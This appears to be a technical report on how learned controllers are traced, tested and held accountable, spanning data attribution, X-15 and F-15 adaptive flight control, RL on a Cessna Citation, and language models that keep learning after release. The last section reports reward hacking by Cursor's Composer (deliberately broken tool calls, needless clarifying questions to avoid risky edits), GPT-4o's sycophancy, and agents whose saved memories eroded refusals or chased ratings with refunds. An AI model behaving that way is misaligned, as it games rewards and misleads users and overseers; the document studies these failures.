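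Data-attribution methods estimate how much each training record contributed to a model's behaviour. The direct way is to remove a record and retrain the model, but doing this for every record takes too much computation, so researchers use approximations based on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights changes a quantity fastest.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record from a trained model. If $f$ is the behaviour we want to explain and $\ell$ is the training loss, removing record $z_i$ from a set of $n$ changes $f$ by about

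$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained model's parameters, and $H$ is the curvature of the average loss at those parameters. Suppose the model is just the average of 2, 4, 4 and 10, which is 5. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the average to 3.75, but the true average would be 3.33. For a simple average, the approximation improves with more records.

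TracIn follows the model through training instead. It adds up the direct effect of every training step that used the record:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i) = \sum_{j:\,z_i \in \mathcal{B}_j} \eta_j\,\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla \ell(\theta_j, z_i)$$

$\mathcal{B}_j$ is the batch of records used at step $j$, and $\eta_j$ is the learning rate. A positive score means the record lowered $f$.

Influence functions assume that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth loss on a fixed dataset. TracIn doesn't need training to have finished, but it leaves out the sensitivity product, which describes how later steps enlarge or shrink the effect of an early update. It also treats the later records as fixed, although in a decision loop removing one record could change all the records that follow.

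Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, warn that the resulting errors may compound exponentially. They avoid the problem by analysing one round of reinforcement learning at a time. Within a round, the controller trains on data it has already collected, so the dataset is fixed. The most harmful records tended to contain wrong estimates of how good an action had been, and removing harmful records improved training. The method is useful for debugging a recent update but less useful for explaining a decision whose cause lies many rounds back.

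In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis across rounds by multiplying step-by-step sensitivities. They separate a record's effect on later updates from its effect on which data the controller collects later. To test the method on two simulated robots, they removed groups of records, retrained with fresh data and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. A score of 1 would mean that the method ranked the effects perfectly, and random rankings should score about 0 on average.

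| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Effect on later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Effect on later updates and later data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the effect on later data made almost no difference, which counts against the worry about self-generated data. But the test covered only two rounds, and the training method penalised large changes in behaviour between rounds, so the data could shift little. The theoretical argument for ignoring the effect also depends on a learning rate that keeps falling, which would eventually stop a controller from adapting. Even the better methods ranked the effects poorly, with scores of about 0.2.

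*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model first learned from ten examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some early responses that contained "QZXBT". In similar earlier runs, retraining without the rewarded responses had made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect, so retraining could confirm the cause.

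Attribution was less successful. About 40% of the responses that the methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to "QZXBT", did at least as well in two of the three runs. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning something, but could not pick out the rewarded responses within those steps. These results come from three runs with one small model, and larger models may behave differently, but any attribution claim should include a comparison with gradient size.

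### What to log, and what it costs

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends building data-recording infrastructure into military AI systems so that they record data "about themselves, by themselves". Each system would log at least its inputs and outputs, and ideally the intermediate steps of its processing. Human observers' notes are too coarse, because two situations that a person would describe in the same words can be different inputs to the system.

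The infrastructure also transmits and stores the data securely. An adversary might partly reconstruct how the system works by reading the logs, or corrupt its later training by altering them. Porter and colleagues leave open what to record inside a system trained by reinforcement learning.

A log that supports exact replay needs a complete starting snapshot, the code, hardware and arithmetic settings, the random draws, and each input as the controller received it. It also needs every outside intervention, such as a restart or a manual correction.

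A replay recalculates the actions, so logging them is not strictly necessary, but it lets engineers check that the replay is correct. To work out what a changed controller would have done, engineers also need the probability of each action at the time, because the reweighting method uses it. A log kept only to meet a legal record-keeping duty may omit some of this information.

The storage a log needs depends on whether the learned state or the inputs are larger. Suppose a controller has 10,000 weights and updates them 100 times a second from 20 sensor readings, with 4 bytes for each number. Saving all the weights after every update takes 14.4 gigabytes an hour. Saving only the readings takes about 29 megabytes an hour, and engineers can recompute the weights from them. Adding a snapshot of the weights every ten minutes takes less than a megabyte an hour and lets engineers start any replay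 at most ten minutes before the event. If the controller also uses a camera that produces 30 one-megabyte images a second, the images alone take 108 gigabytes an hour.

That is a reason to save summaries, but a summary may lack the information needed to answer later questions. Nautiyal's training logs stored hashes, which are short codes that can identify a text but can't be turned back into it. When the analysis required individual responses, Nautiyal had to generate new ones from a saved model, so the analysis didn't use the original responses.

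### Who answers for the decision?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. It gives the example of a lift that learns from a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making the executive miss an important meeting.

The argument starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for normal use as described in the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. Neither rule applies to the lift, because no operator decided to leave the executive waiting, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the wait once the lift had changed its own parameters after leaving the factory.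 Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so we can't simply call the wait a defect.

Matthias argues that the manufacturer lacked control over a particular failure because it couldn't predict it, but this step is weak. The manufacturer could have programmed the lift to answer any call that had waited five minutes, whatever it had learned. It could also have used simulations to estimate how often long waits would occur. Matthias rejects such statistics because they don't guarantee that a particular lift will work, but we would expect a manufacturer to consider them before selling it. He accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without adequate warnings, but treats this as a separate matter.

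Several replies focus on the people behind the machine. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes people as answerable for an action when they can give their reasons for it, and assigns responsibility for an AI agent's actions to its users and to the developers who design and supervise it. By that standard, a company that chose to install the lift remains answerable for that choice, even if nobody can explain what the lift did on the 34th floor. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that many people are usually responsible when AI causes harm, and *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap.

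Others accept that there is a gap but disagree about what to do. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a proposal for autonomous weapons in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance, and compares it to some self-driving car makers' pledges to take responsibility for accidents. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), none of the proposed solutions to the moral problem has won general agreement, and legal rules about who pays often avoid that problem.

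The replies based on deployment seem the strongest for the systems discussed here, because they don't depend on reconstructing a history that never happened. Suppose a health app uses the two-option learner and sends someone the less effective message for months. The developers can't establish from the log that this person would have received the better message if not for one early failure. But before release, they could have calculated that at least one run in five would settle on the worse option, and they can still explain why they chose a learner that might never try the better option again.

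## Adaptive flight control, from the X-15 to reinforcement learning in flight

Engineers have flown self-adjusting controllers since the late 1950s. Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) mention one in production on a guided bomb, but none had reached commercial aircraft by then. Konatala, Müller and colleagues report in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024) that the FAA had still not certified one for US civil airspace. One of the flights over these decades ended in a fatal accident, which investigators were still analysing almost fifty years later.

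### A controller that looked for the edge of stability

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to turn an aircraft, so it used small rockets instead. On the way down, the tail became effective again very quickly. A flight controller steadies an aircraft by moving the tail to counter unwanted rotation, and its gain is how far it moves the tail for a given rate of rotation. A gain that suits thin air is much too high for the denser air below.

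Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot could select. The third carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that set its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised each gain to the edge of instability, called the critical gain, where the control loop began to oscillate slightly. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The learned state was therefore only three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. The designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, because the controller used the oscillation to find the limit.

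A simplified example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the loop is stable as long as the gain times the tail's effectiveness stays below 2, and the gain can't exceed 8. In thin air the effectiveness is 0.1, so even at maximum gain the product is only 0.8, nothing oscillates, and the gain stays at 8. During descent, the product reaches 2 when the effectiveness reaches 0.25. After that, the gain has to fall in proportion as the effectiveness rises. If the gain is still 8 when the effectiveness reaches 1, it is four times too high.

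On the real aircraft, the gain often fell late because slack in the control linkages absorbed small oscillations. The gain stayed high until a larger disturbance took up the slack. The gain could also drift too high in calm flight because there was no motion to measure, and turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could push it too low.

Engineers had already flown the same concept on an F-101 fighter, but the F-101 had much less slack than the X-15. They discovered the problem when they connected the MH-96 to a ground simulator with a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls. They eliminated most of the resulting shaking by slowing the controller's servos to match the tail actuators and by making the gain drop faster. Isolation failed here because engineers could learn little about the mechanical details of one aircraft from successful flights on another.

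In the simulator, pilots could fly the X-15 with the MH-96 even after engineers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics so much that it was impossible to control without help. But those results apply to the controller near its critical gain, and NASA found that in flight it was not near that gain most of the time. In flight, pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain systems, except in thin air, where they preferred it.

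### The loss of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 on its 65th flight. The table shortens the detailed timeline that Barshi, Statler and Orr give in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor of an experiment on the wingtip begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
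| about 2:20 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

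The MH-96 could have contributed at two points. According to Barshi and colleagues, Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance. NASA's report suggests how this could have happened. Electrical noise could lower the controller's gains, which it used to decide when to bring in the rockets. In an example from the report, noise degraded the controller so badly that the pilot switched to controlling the rockets by hand.

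The second contribution came after the spin. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and could move no faster than 26 degrees a second. A large pitch command could use all of that speed and leave none for roll. Large, slow commands could also saturate the electronics and hide the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer measured. The loop then appeared quiet, so the gain changer raised the gain further. Once the gain passed its critical value, the oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and then sustained itself.

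Åström's later warning about fitting a model to bad data applies even to this learner, which adjusted only three numbers. The update rule worked as designed, but its input signal no longer showed how close the loop was to instability.

This kind of failure was already known. Engineers had recognised during development that the tail might not keep up with large commands. The same instability made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights, and Barshi and colleagues list the tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as known. More testing might have revealed more about the instability, but the programme already had enough evidence to be concerned.

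### What investigators still dispute

Some of the disagreement is about the pilot. The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to a form of vertigo and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and showing the aircraft's heading in the control room. Barshi and colleagues, however, found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

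They propose another explanation, that Adams misread the aircraft's main attitude display. He had switched it from its normal mode to a rarely used precision mode, and his later inputs fit someone reading it as if it were still in the normal mode. This seems more plausible than vertigo because it explains particular control movements, but nobody can confirm what he thought he was seeing.

The accounts also differ about how the aircraft broke up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive loads to the rapid movement of the control surfaces. NASA's 1971 report describes a loss of damping, which let the aircraft's own motions after the spin continue until they exceeded its structural limits. Switching off the MH-96 would have removed the cause if the moving surfaces did the damage, but if the main problem was the lack of damping, Adams would still have had to steady the aircraft by hand.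 Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had ended the mission when the warnings appeared.

Researchers have since used simulation to study the controller's role in the accident. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduces the circumstances with a nonlinear model of the aircraft and a detailed model of the MH-96. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, by Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), reconstructs the flight data and reaches new conclusions about why the controller behaved as it did. It analyzes electrical, instrument and control failures together, which suits this accident because each failure made the others harder to notice. The same three people also wrote the human-factors account, so this analysis isn't independent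 support for it.

### The F-15 that learned its own aerodynamics

NASA later tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The aircraft had extra control surfaces near the nose, steerable engine nozzles and electronic flight controls.

The first version learned corrections to the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how strongly it responds to changes in its motion or control surfaces. According to SpaceNews, a network trained before flight supplied the expected derivatives, a second program estimated the actual ones in flight, and a third learned the differences and stored them by flight condition. If the trained network predicted 2 units of pitching acceleration per degree of tail movement and the aircraft produced 1.5, the stored correction at that speed and altitude would be −0.5.

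An engineer can check a correction like this against wind-tunnel data, or notice that it has the wrong sign. Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach indirect, because the system first estimates something about the aircraft and then uses that estimate to work out the control settings. A direct adaptive controller changes its control settings without such an estimate. It has fewer steps in which an error can arise, but its learned numbers may not correspond to anything an engineer can measure.

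NASA's second version used direct adaptive control. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a test that simulated a failure in which one of the movable horizontal tail surfaces froze. Simulating the failure let the engineers repeat the same condition with the network switched on or off, without damaging an aircraft.

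The precautions were mostly limits on where and how the system flew. A NASA fact sheet describes ground bench tests followed by flights in a limited range of conditions. The learning ran on a single-channel NASA research processor, which had no duplicate to take over if it failed. A single-channel computer can be acceptable for research if the rest of the aircraft keeps it safe, but it would be hard to justify as the only controller on an airliner.

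Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that previous flights had shown a potential for better performance. They then modified the neural-network approach and compared different versions in flight. Each revision is a reason to be cautious about the earlier evidence, because changing the update rule changes what the aircraft will learn from the same failure.

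### What certification still lacked

Konatala and colleagues summarise the gaps that earlier work on certifying adaptive controllers had found:

- Nobody had defined adequate specifications for an adaptive controller.
- Engineers had difficulty proving that it would not become unstable.
- They lacked accurate simulations that included nonlinear effects.
- They had no effective tools for monitoring the learning.
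- They needed a certification plan that covered robustness and sensitivity to the control architecture.
- Some intelligent and reasoning algorithms were not deterministic.

The X-15 illustrates several of these. Its slack linkages and slow actuators introduced nonlinear effects, and its gain changer had no separate monitor to detect that the oscillation signal had become misleading.

The FAA's study examined how such a system might fit the existing software standards. In the first phase, NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the technology. In the second, a team at Honeywell assessed one representative flight controller against DO-178B and DO-178C. The team excluded controllers that rewrite their own code or evolve by random mutation, because these seemed extremely hard to model. It also required the learned parameters to stay in ranges that guarantee stability, and the control error to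 shrink to nearly zero. The conclusions therefore concern an adaptive controller chosen partly because it might be certifiable.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of testing is "insuperable unless guided by analysis". Engineers should first define the safety properties of the whole system, then use mathematical models and proofs to show that the design has them. They can then use the software standard as usual, to check that the code implements the design. The table shows how well the main parts of that check work.

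| Part of software assurance | With the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Checking code against its requirements | Survives, if the requirements are complete and verifiable |
| Tracing requirements through to verification | Survives, and must also cover the system's safety properties |
| Qualifying the software tools | Survives without changes |
| Predicting the result of each test | Needs a mathematical model of the learning |
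| Showing by testing that requirements hold for every learned value | Fails |
| Measuring how completely the tests cover the system | Works for code, but has no known equivalent for learned values |
| Showing that the compiled code conforms and meets its deadlines | Remains uncertain because the available analysis tools have gaps |

The distinction matters for test coverage. The toy heater calculates its order in one line of code, so a single test achieves complete coverage of that line, but it uses only one value of $\theta$.

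One remedy would be to divide the learned values into a few groups, each made up of values that behave alike. The heater's wiring requirement needs only two groups, one on each side of the 0.86 limit. Wilkinson and colleagues say that adaptive systems need such a technique and a way to measure coverage of the groups, but that neither exists yet.

They didn't complete their comparison with the standard either, because they ran out of resources before they could decide whether learning caused a special difficulty for some objectives. Their statement that the regulations need no major change is therefore only partly reassuring. The regulations may be able to accept the evidence, but engineers don't yet have all the methods to produce it.

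### Five safety objectives and the X-15

The most practical part of the study is a set of safety objectives for the example controller.

| Objective | Suggested means |
|---|---|
| Establish during development that learning is stable and converges | Mathematical proofs, with stated assumptions and limits |
| Keep learning stable during flight | Limits on inputs and learned values, and monitors that trigger a recovery |
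| Use the adaptive controller only when appropriate | Rules for engaging and disengaging it |
| Avoid sudden movements when it engages or disengages | A gradual transition, and learning before engagement |
| Avoid learning from noise or uninformative data | Learning only when the signals vary enough |

The last objective addresses the MH-96's tendency to raise its gains when the aircraft was barely moving. The limits on learned values are less satisfactory, because the MH-96 already had a maximum gain. In one of the earlier incidents, the pitch gain was at that maximum, which was far above the critical value for the flight condition. A range wide enough for thin air allowed gains that were too high in denser air.

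A useful limit would therefore have to change with the aircraft's speed and altitude. To set one, the designers would need some of the aerodynamic knowledge that the adaptive controller was supposed to make unnecessary. A rough upper bound might be enough, but the controller would then depend partly on a model of the aircraft.

### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

In November 2022 and August 2023, researchers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology flew a reinforcement-learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet certified under the European rules for large aircraft. Konatala and colleagues describe these as the first such flights on this category of aircraft. They chose an algorithm called incremental approximate dynamic programming, partly because it has few learned parameters and engineers can interpret them.

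Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, explain how it works. The controller estimates how the aircraft's motion changes from one moment to the next. We can write this local model as

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F_t\,\Delta x_t + G_t\,\Delta u_t$$

Here $\Delta x$ is a small change in the measured motion and $\Delta u$ a small change in the control surfaces. $F_t$ describes how the motion continues without new control movements, and $G_t$ describes the effect of the controls. The controller updates both by recursive least squares, which fits the model to incoming measurements and gives older ones less weight.

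The controller uses a third learned quantity, the matrix $P$, to estimate the long-term cost of its current state $s$ as $s^\top P s$. The cost rises with errors in following the commanded rotation rate. The controller chooses a small movement of the control surface that should reduce this cost, adds it to the surface's current position and repeats the process.

Suppose one degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by 0.4 degrees a second. Ignoring $F_t$, a controller with the right estimate would move the elevator half a degree to raise the pitch rate by 0.2 degrees a second. If it had learned −0.4 instead, it would move the elevator half a degree the other way and lower the pitch rate by the same amount. Two of the pitch trials failed with inverted model parameters. This resembles the toy example in which the controller's valve was fitted backwards.

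The learning could change $F_t$, $G_t$ and $P$, and through them the movement of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The engineers fixed the learning settings and the relative importance of different costs before each flight. They tested pitch and roll separately, holding the other controls at their trimmed positions. An automatic program supplied the commands, so the trials did not test how the controller would interact with a pilot's commands.

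### The route from desktop to aircraft

The team checked the controller in four stages. They first tested it on a detailed computer model of the Citation, then converted it into C code and tested it on the same model. Next, they ran the code in real time against a simulated aircraft. Finally, they connected it to the parked Citation's sensors and control servos. Before flight, they also used simulations to determine how much data the algorithm needed to settle and how heavy a computing load it could impose.

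During flight, the Citation's experimental fly-by-wire system carried out the controller's commands. An onboard computer streamed selected data so engineers could watch the learning. The pilots and technicians had agreed on limits for airspace and operating conditions beforehand, and the pilots trimmed the aircraft before each trial.

Konatala and colleagues wrote 15 specifications and checked 11 of them, including reproducible results, sensitivity to sensor noise and whether engineers could explain the learning after a flight. The four they didn't check covered turbulence and wind, response quality (such as overshoot), tolerance of engine failure, and handling qualities. The missing engine-failure test is an important gap because recovery from failures is the main reason for developing the controller.

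In the earlier trials, the controller stopped learning before it was assessed. In the first successful pitch trial, it spent 20 seconds learning the model from a scripted elevator movement, then 40 seconds training. The engineers then froze the trained controller and tested it for another 40 seconds. In later trials, the controller only learned the model for the first 20 to 25 seconds, then continued learning while it followed the commands.

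A small oscillating signal kept the data informative, much as Åström had recommended. The engineers also reset all the learned parameters after every trial.

### What the 21 trials showed

| Learning during assessment | Axis | Trials | Trials that met the specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Pitch | 7 | 5 |
| Stopped | Roll | 3 | 0 |
| Continued | Pitch | 3 | 3 |
| Continued | Roll | 8 | 8 |

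Continued learning met the specifications in all 11 trials, compared with 5 of 10 when learning stopped. This doesn't prove that continued learning was better, because the team tried it second, after it had found that some of the initial learning periods were too short and had refined the test signals. To separate the effect of continued learning from the effects of these changes, the team would have had to alternate the two methods with the same settings.

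Eleven successes are also too few to establish reliability. If the trials were independent, a controller that failed one trial in five would still succeed 11 times in a row about 9% of the time. The pass mark wasn't very strict, since some successful trials had oscillating responses.

The most interesting trials changed the aircraft's configuration. The controller followed roll commands with the landing gear and flaps up, with the gear down, and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees. It had no information about these changes, but it remained stable in every configuration, with slight oscillation at 40 degrees of flap. To see whether the learning had responded to the aircraft, Konatala and colleagues compared the learned matrices over time, using sums such as

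$$\sum_t \lVert P_{\text{normal}}(t) - P_{\text{flaps}}(t)\rVert_F$$

The vertical bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. $P$ differed most from its value in the first normal trial when the flaps were at 40 degrees, which makes physical sense because that setting greatly changes the aerodynamics. The estimates of control effectiveness, $G_t$, varied too much to compare easily.

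This is reasonable evidence that the controller learned something about the aircraft, but it rests on one pair of normal trials, which is too few to show how much the matrices usually vary when nothing has changed.

The pilots also changed the configuration before engaging the controller, so it learned each one from the beginning, with time to collect clean data. A sudden failure would leave it with an outdated model in an aircraft that might already be departing from controlled flight, and twenty seconds of initial learning could be too long. The tests show that the same software can learn to control four versions of one aircraft, which is useful evidence about isolation, but they don't show that it can recover from an abrupt change.

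### Which assumptions survived in the air

Of the three properties, the engineers preserved reproducibility best. On the F-15, they could repeat a simulated failure with learning on or off. On the Citation, they reset the learned state, trimmed the aircraft and repeated the same task at similar speeds and altitudes. The reset removes path dependence between trials but, as with the toy heater, the results apply only to a controller that starts from the reset state.

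They preserved some traceability by keeping the learned state small and physically meaningful. On the Citation, engineers could connect two failures to inverted model parameters. The FAA study would link safety requirements to permitted ranges for such parameters. The X-15 shows that this link can be sound on paper and still fail if the permitted range does not account for the flight condition.

Engineers could not adequately test the adaptive controllers in isolation. The X-15's problems appeared only when engineers connected the controller to the right linkages, and the Citation team did its final ground tests on the actual aircraft for similar reasons. Testers therefore evaluated the controller and aircraft together, within limited flight conditions. Those limits made the results easier to interpret but also excluded the sudden failures and severe disturbances in which a pilot would most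 want an adaptive controller.

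## Language-model systems that keep learning after release

After each trial on the Citation, engineers erased everything the controller had learned. A company that sells a language model may not want to do that, because what the product has learned from its users can be part of its value. The product can change after release through stored memory, retraining on users' responses, or updates to its weights during a task.

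| How the product changes | What changes | What a benchmark score from before release still describes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory and self-written instructions | The text and tools that the model uses | The product with an empty memory |
| Retraining on user responses | The weights, with each new version | The version that took the test, until the developer replaces it |
| Weight updates during a task | The weights, while the model works | The model at the start of its first task |

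### Retraining every few hours

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model using records of which suggestions users accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

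In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns most by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The training method follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

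Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the probability of suggestion $a$, and $R$ is the reward. This estimate works only with suggestions from the model that Cursor is updating, so the company has to release each version to get the data for the next. In the formula, the distribution of code, $P$, also does not depend on the model, although an accepted suggestion changes the code that the model receives next. Cursor's actual reward accounts for some follow-up suggestions, which may capture part of this effect.

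The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, a Cursor model that edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs the new version on several benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if scores have not dropped significantly. A cycle takes about five hours, so a benchmark score could be 33 versions out of date after a week.

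An A/B test of Composer 1.5 found that 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The post reporting the test gives no margins of error, so these small differences are hard to judge. Slow decline is also hard to detect if each version only has to match the one before. A loss of 0.1 points per version would look like noise in any single comparison but would add up to 3.3 points over the 33 versions released in a week.

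Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. One arose because Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other problem came from a reward based partly on the model's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward. Tab also avoids a penalty by showing nothing, which earns 0. This restraint is useful in Tab, but a coding agent has to make difficult edits.

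Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done. That is plausible for obvious failures, but a user may find a clarifying question reasonable. Changing the reward also makes later versions harder to compare. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can miss drift even when every update is recorded, because the criterion for selecting updates may have changed too.

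### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an example of batch updating, since the model's weights did not change between releases.

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release.

| Check | Result |
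|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI gave the favourable user results more weight than the experts' doubts. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

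The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, as with the entangled models that Sculley and colleagues described. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings to measure their effect.

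The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it also measured approval, partly through the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people should therefore do well on it. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on users' approval, such as how often the model endorsed a false claim.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned trials with volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected little change.

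### Learning, chance or a new model?

An unannounced update can look like learning. Suppose an assistant that remembers its user becomes more agreeable over a month. It may have learned to agree, the provider may have replaced the model, or the tester may have drawn an unusual set of random answers. (Server load can also change the answers, even at temperature zero.)

A frozen copy with an empty memory can help tell these explanations apart, provided the tester gives it the same questions on the same days. The figures below are invented.

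| Agreement with false claims | First week | Fifth week |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 10% | 18% |
| Copy with memory | 10% | 30% |

The frozen copy rose by 8 points, which could be due to a new model but not to memory. The other copy rose by 20 points, so the remaining 12 would be due to memory. This subtraction assumes that the new model responds to the stored notes much as the old one would have.

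With 100 questions in each cell, the 12-point estimate would have a standard error of about 7 points, making it weak evidence. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 2 points. But asking more questions about one run can't reveal path dependence, so the tester also has to repeat the whole history to see whether the order of events matters.

### Memory that weakens refusals

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent changes itself in a way that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour.

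In Shao and colleagues' clearest experiment on memory, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and saved strategies from them. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any memories and 54.4% afterwards. The rate at which it completed the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights did not change. Instructing the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to only 66.9%.

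Memories can also lead an agent to repeat whatever earned approval before. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with 10 questions every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning. This was one simulated history, so it doesn't show how often or when such a collapse would happen.

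The results for self-made tools are harder to interpret. In each of 25 cases, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, a tool that unpacks archives might later receive one designed to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely.

In 34.5% of cases the saved tool was itself vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, and an agent with no saved tools might have made similar mistakes. To measure the effect of reuse, testers would need to compare these agents with agents that had to write a new tool each time.

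An agent that saves something has not necessarily learned it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the agent may never retrieve the stored item, may use it badly, or may behave worse because of it.

### Newer comparisons with a frozen copy

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. In each of 48 sequences, the agent could learn from five ordinary tasks, then took five safety tests with learning switched off. No attacker was involved. In one case an agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

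Across three models, the agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their frozen copies failed none. The difference is partly due to how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only initial tests that the frozen copy passed. A program then rewrote each one up to five times to find a version that the learning agent failed and the frozen copy passed.

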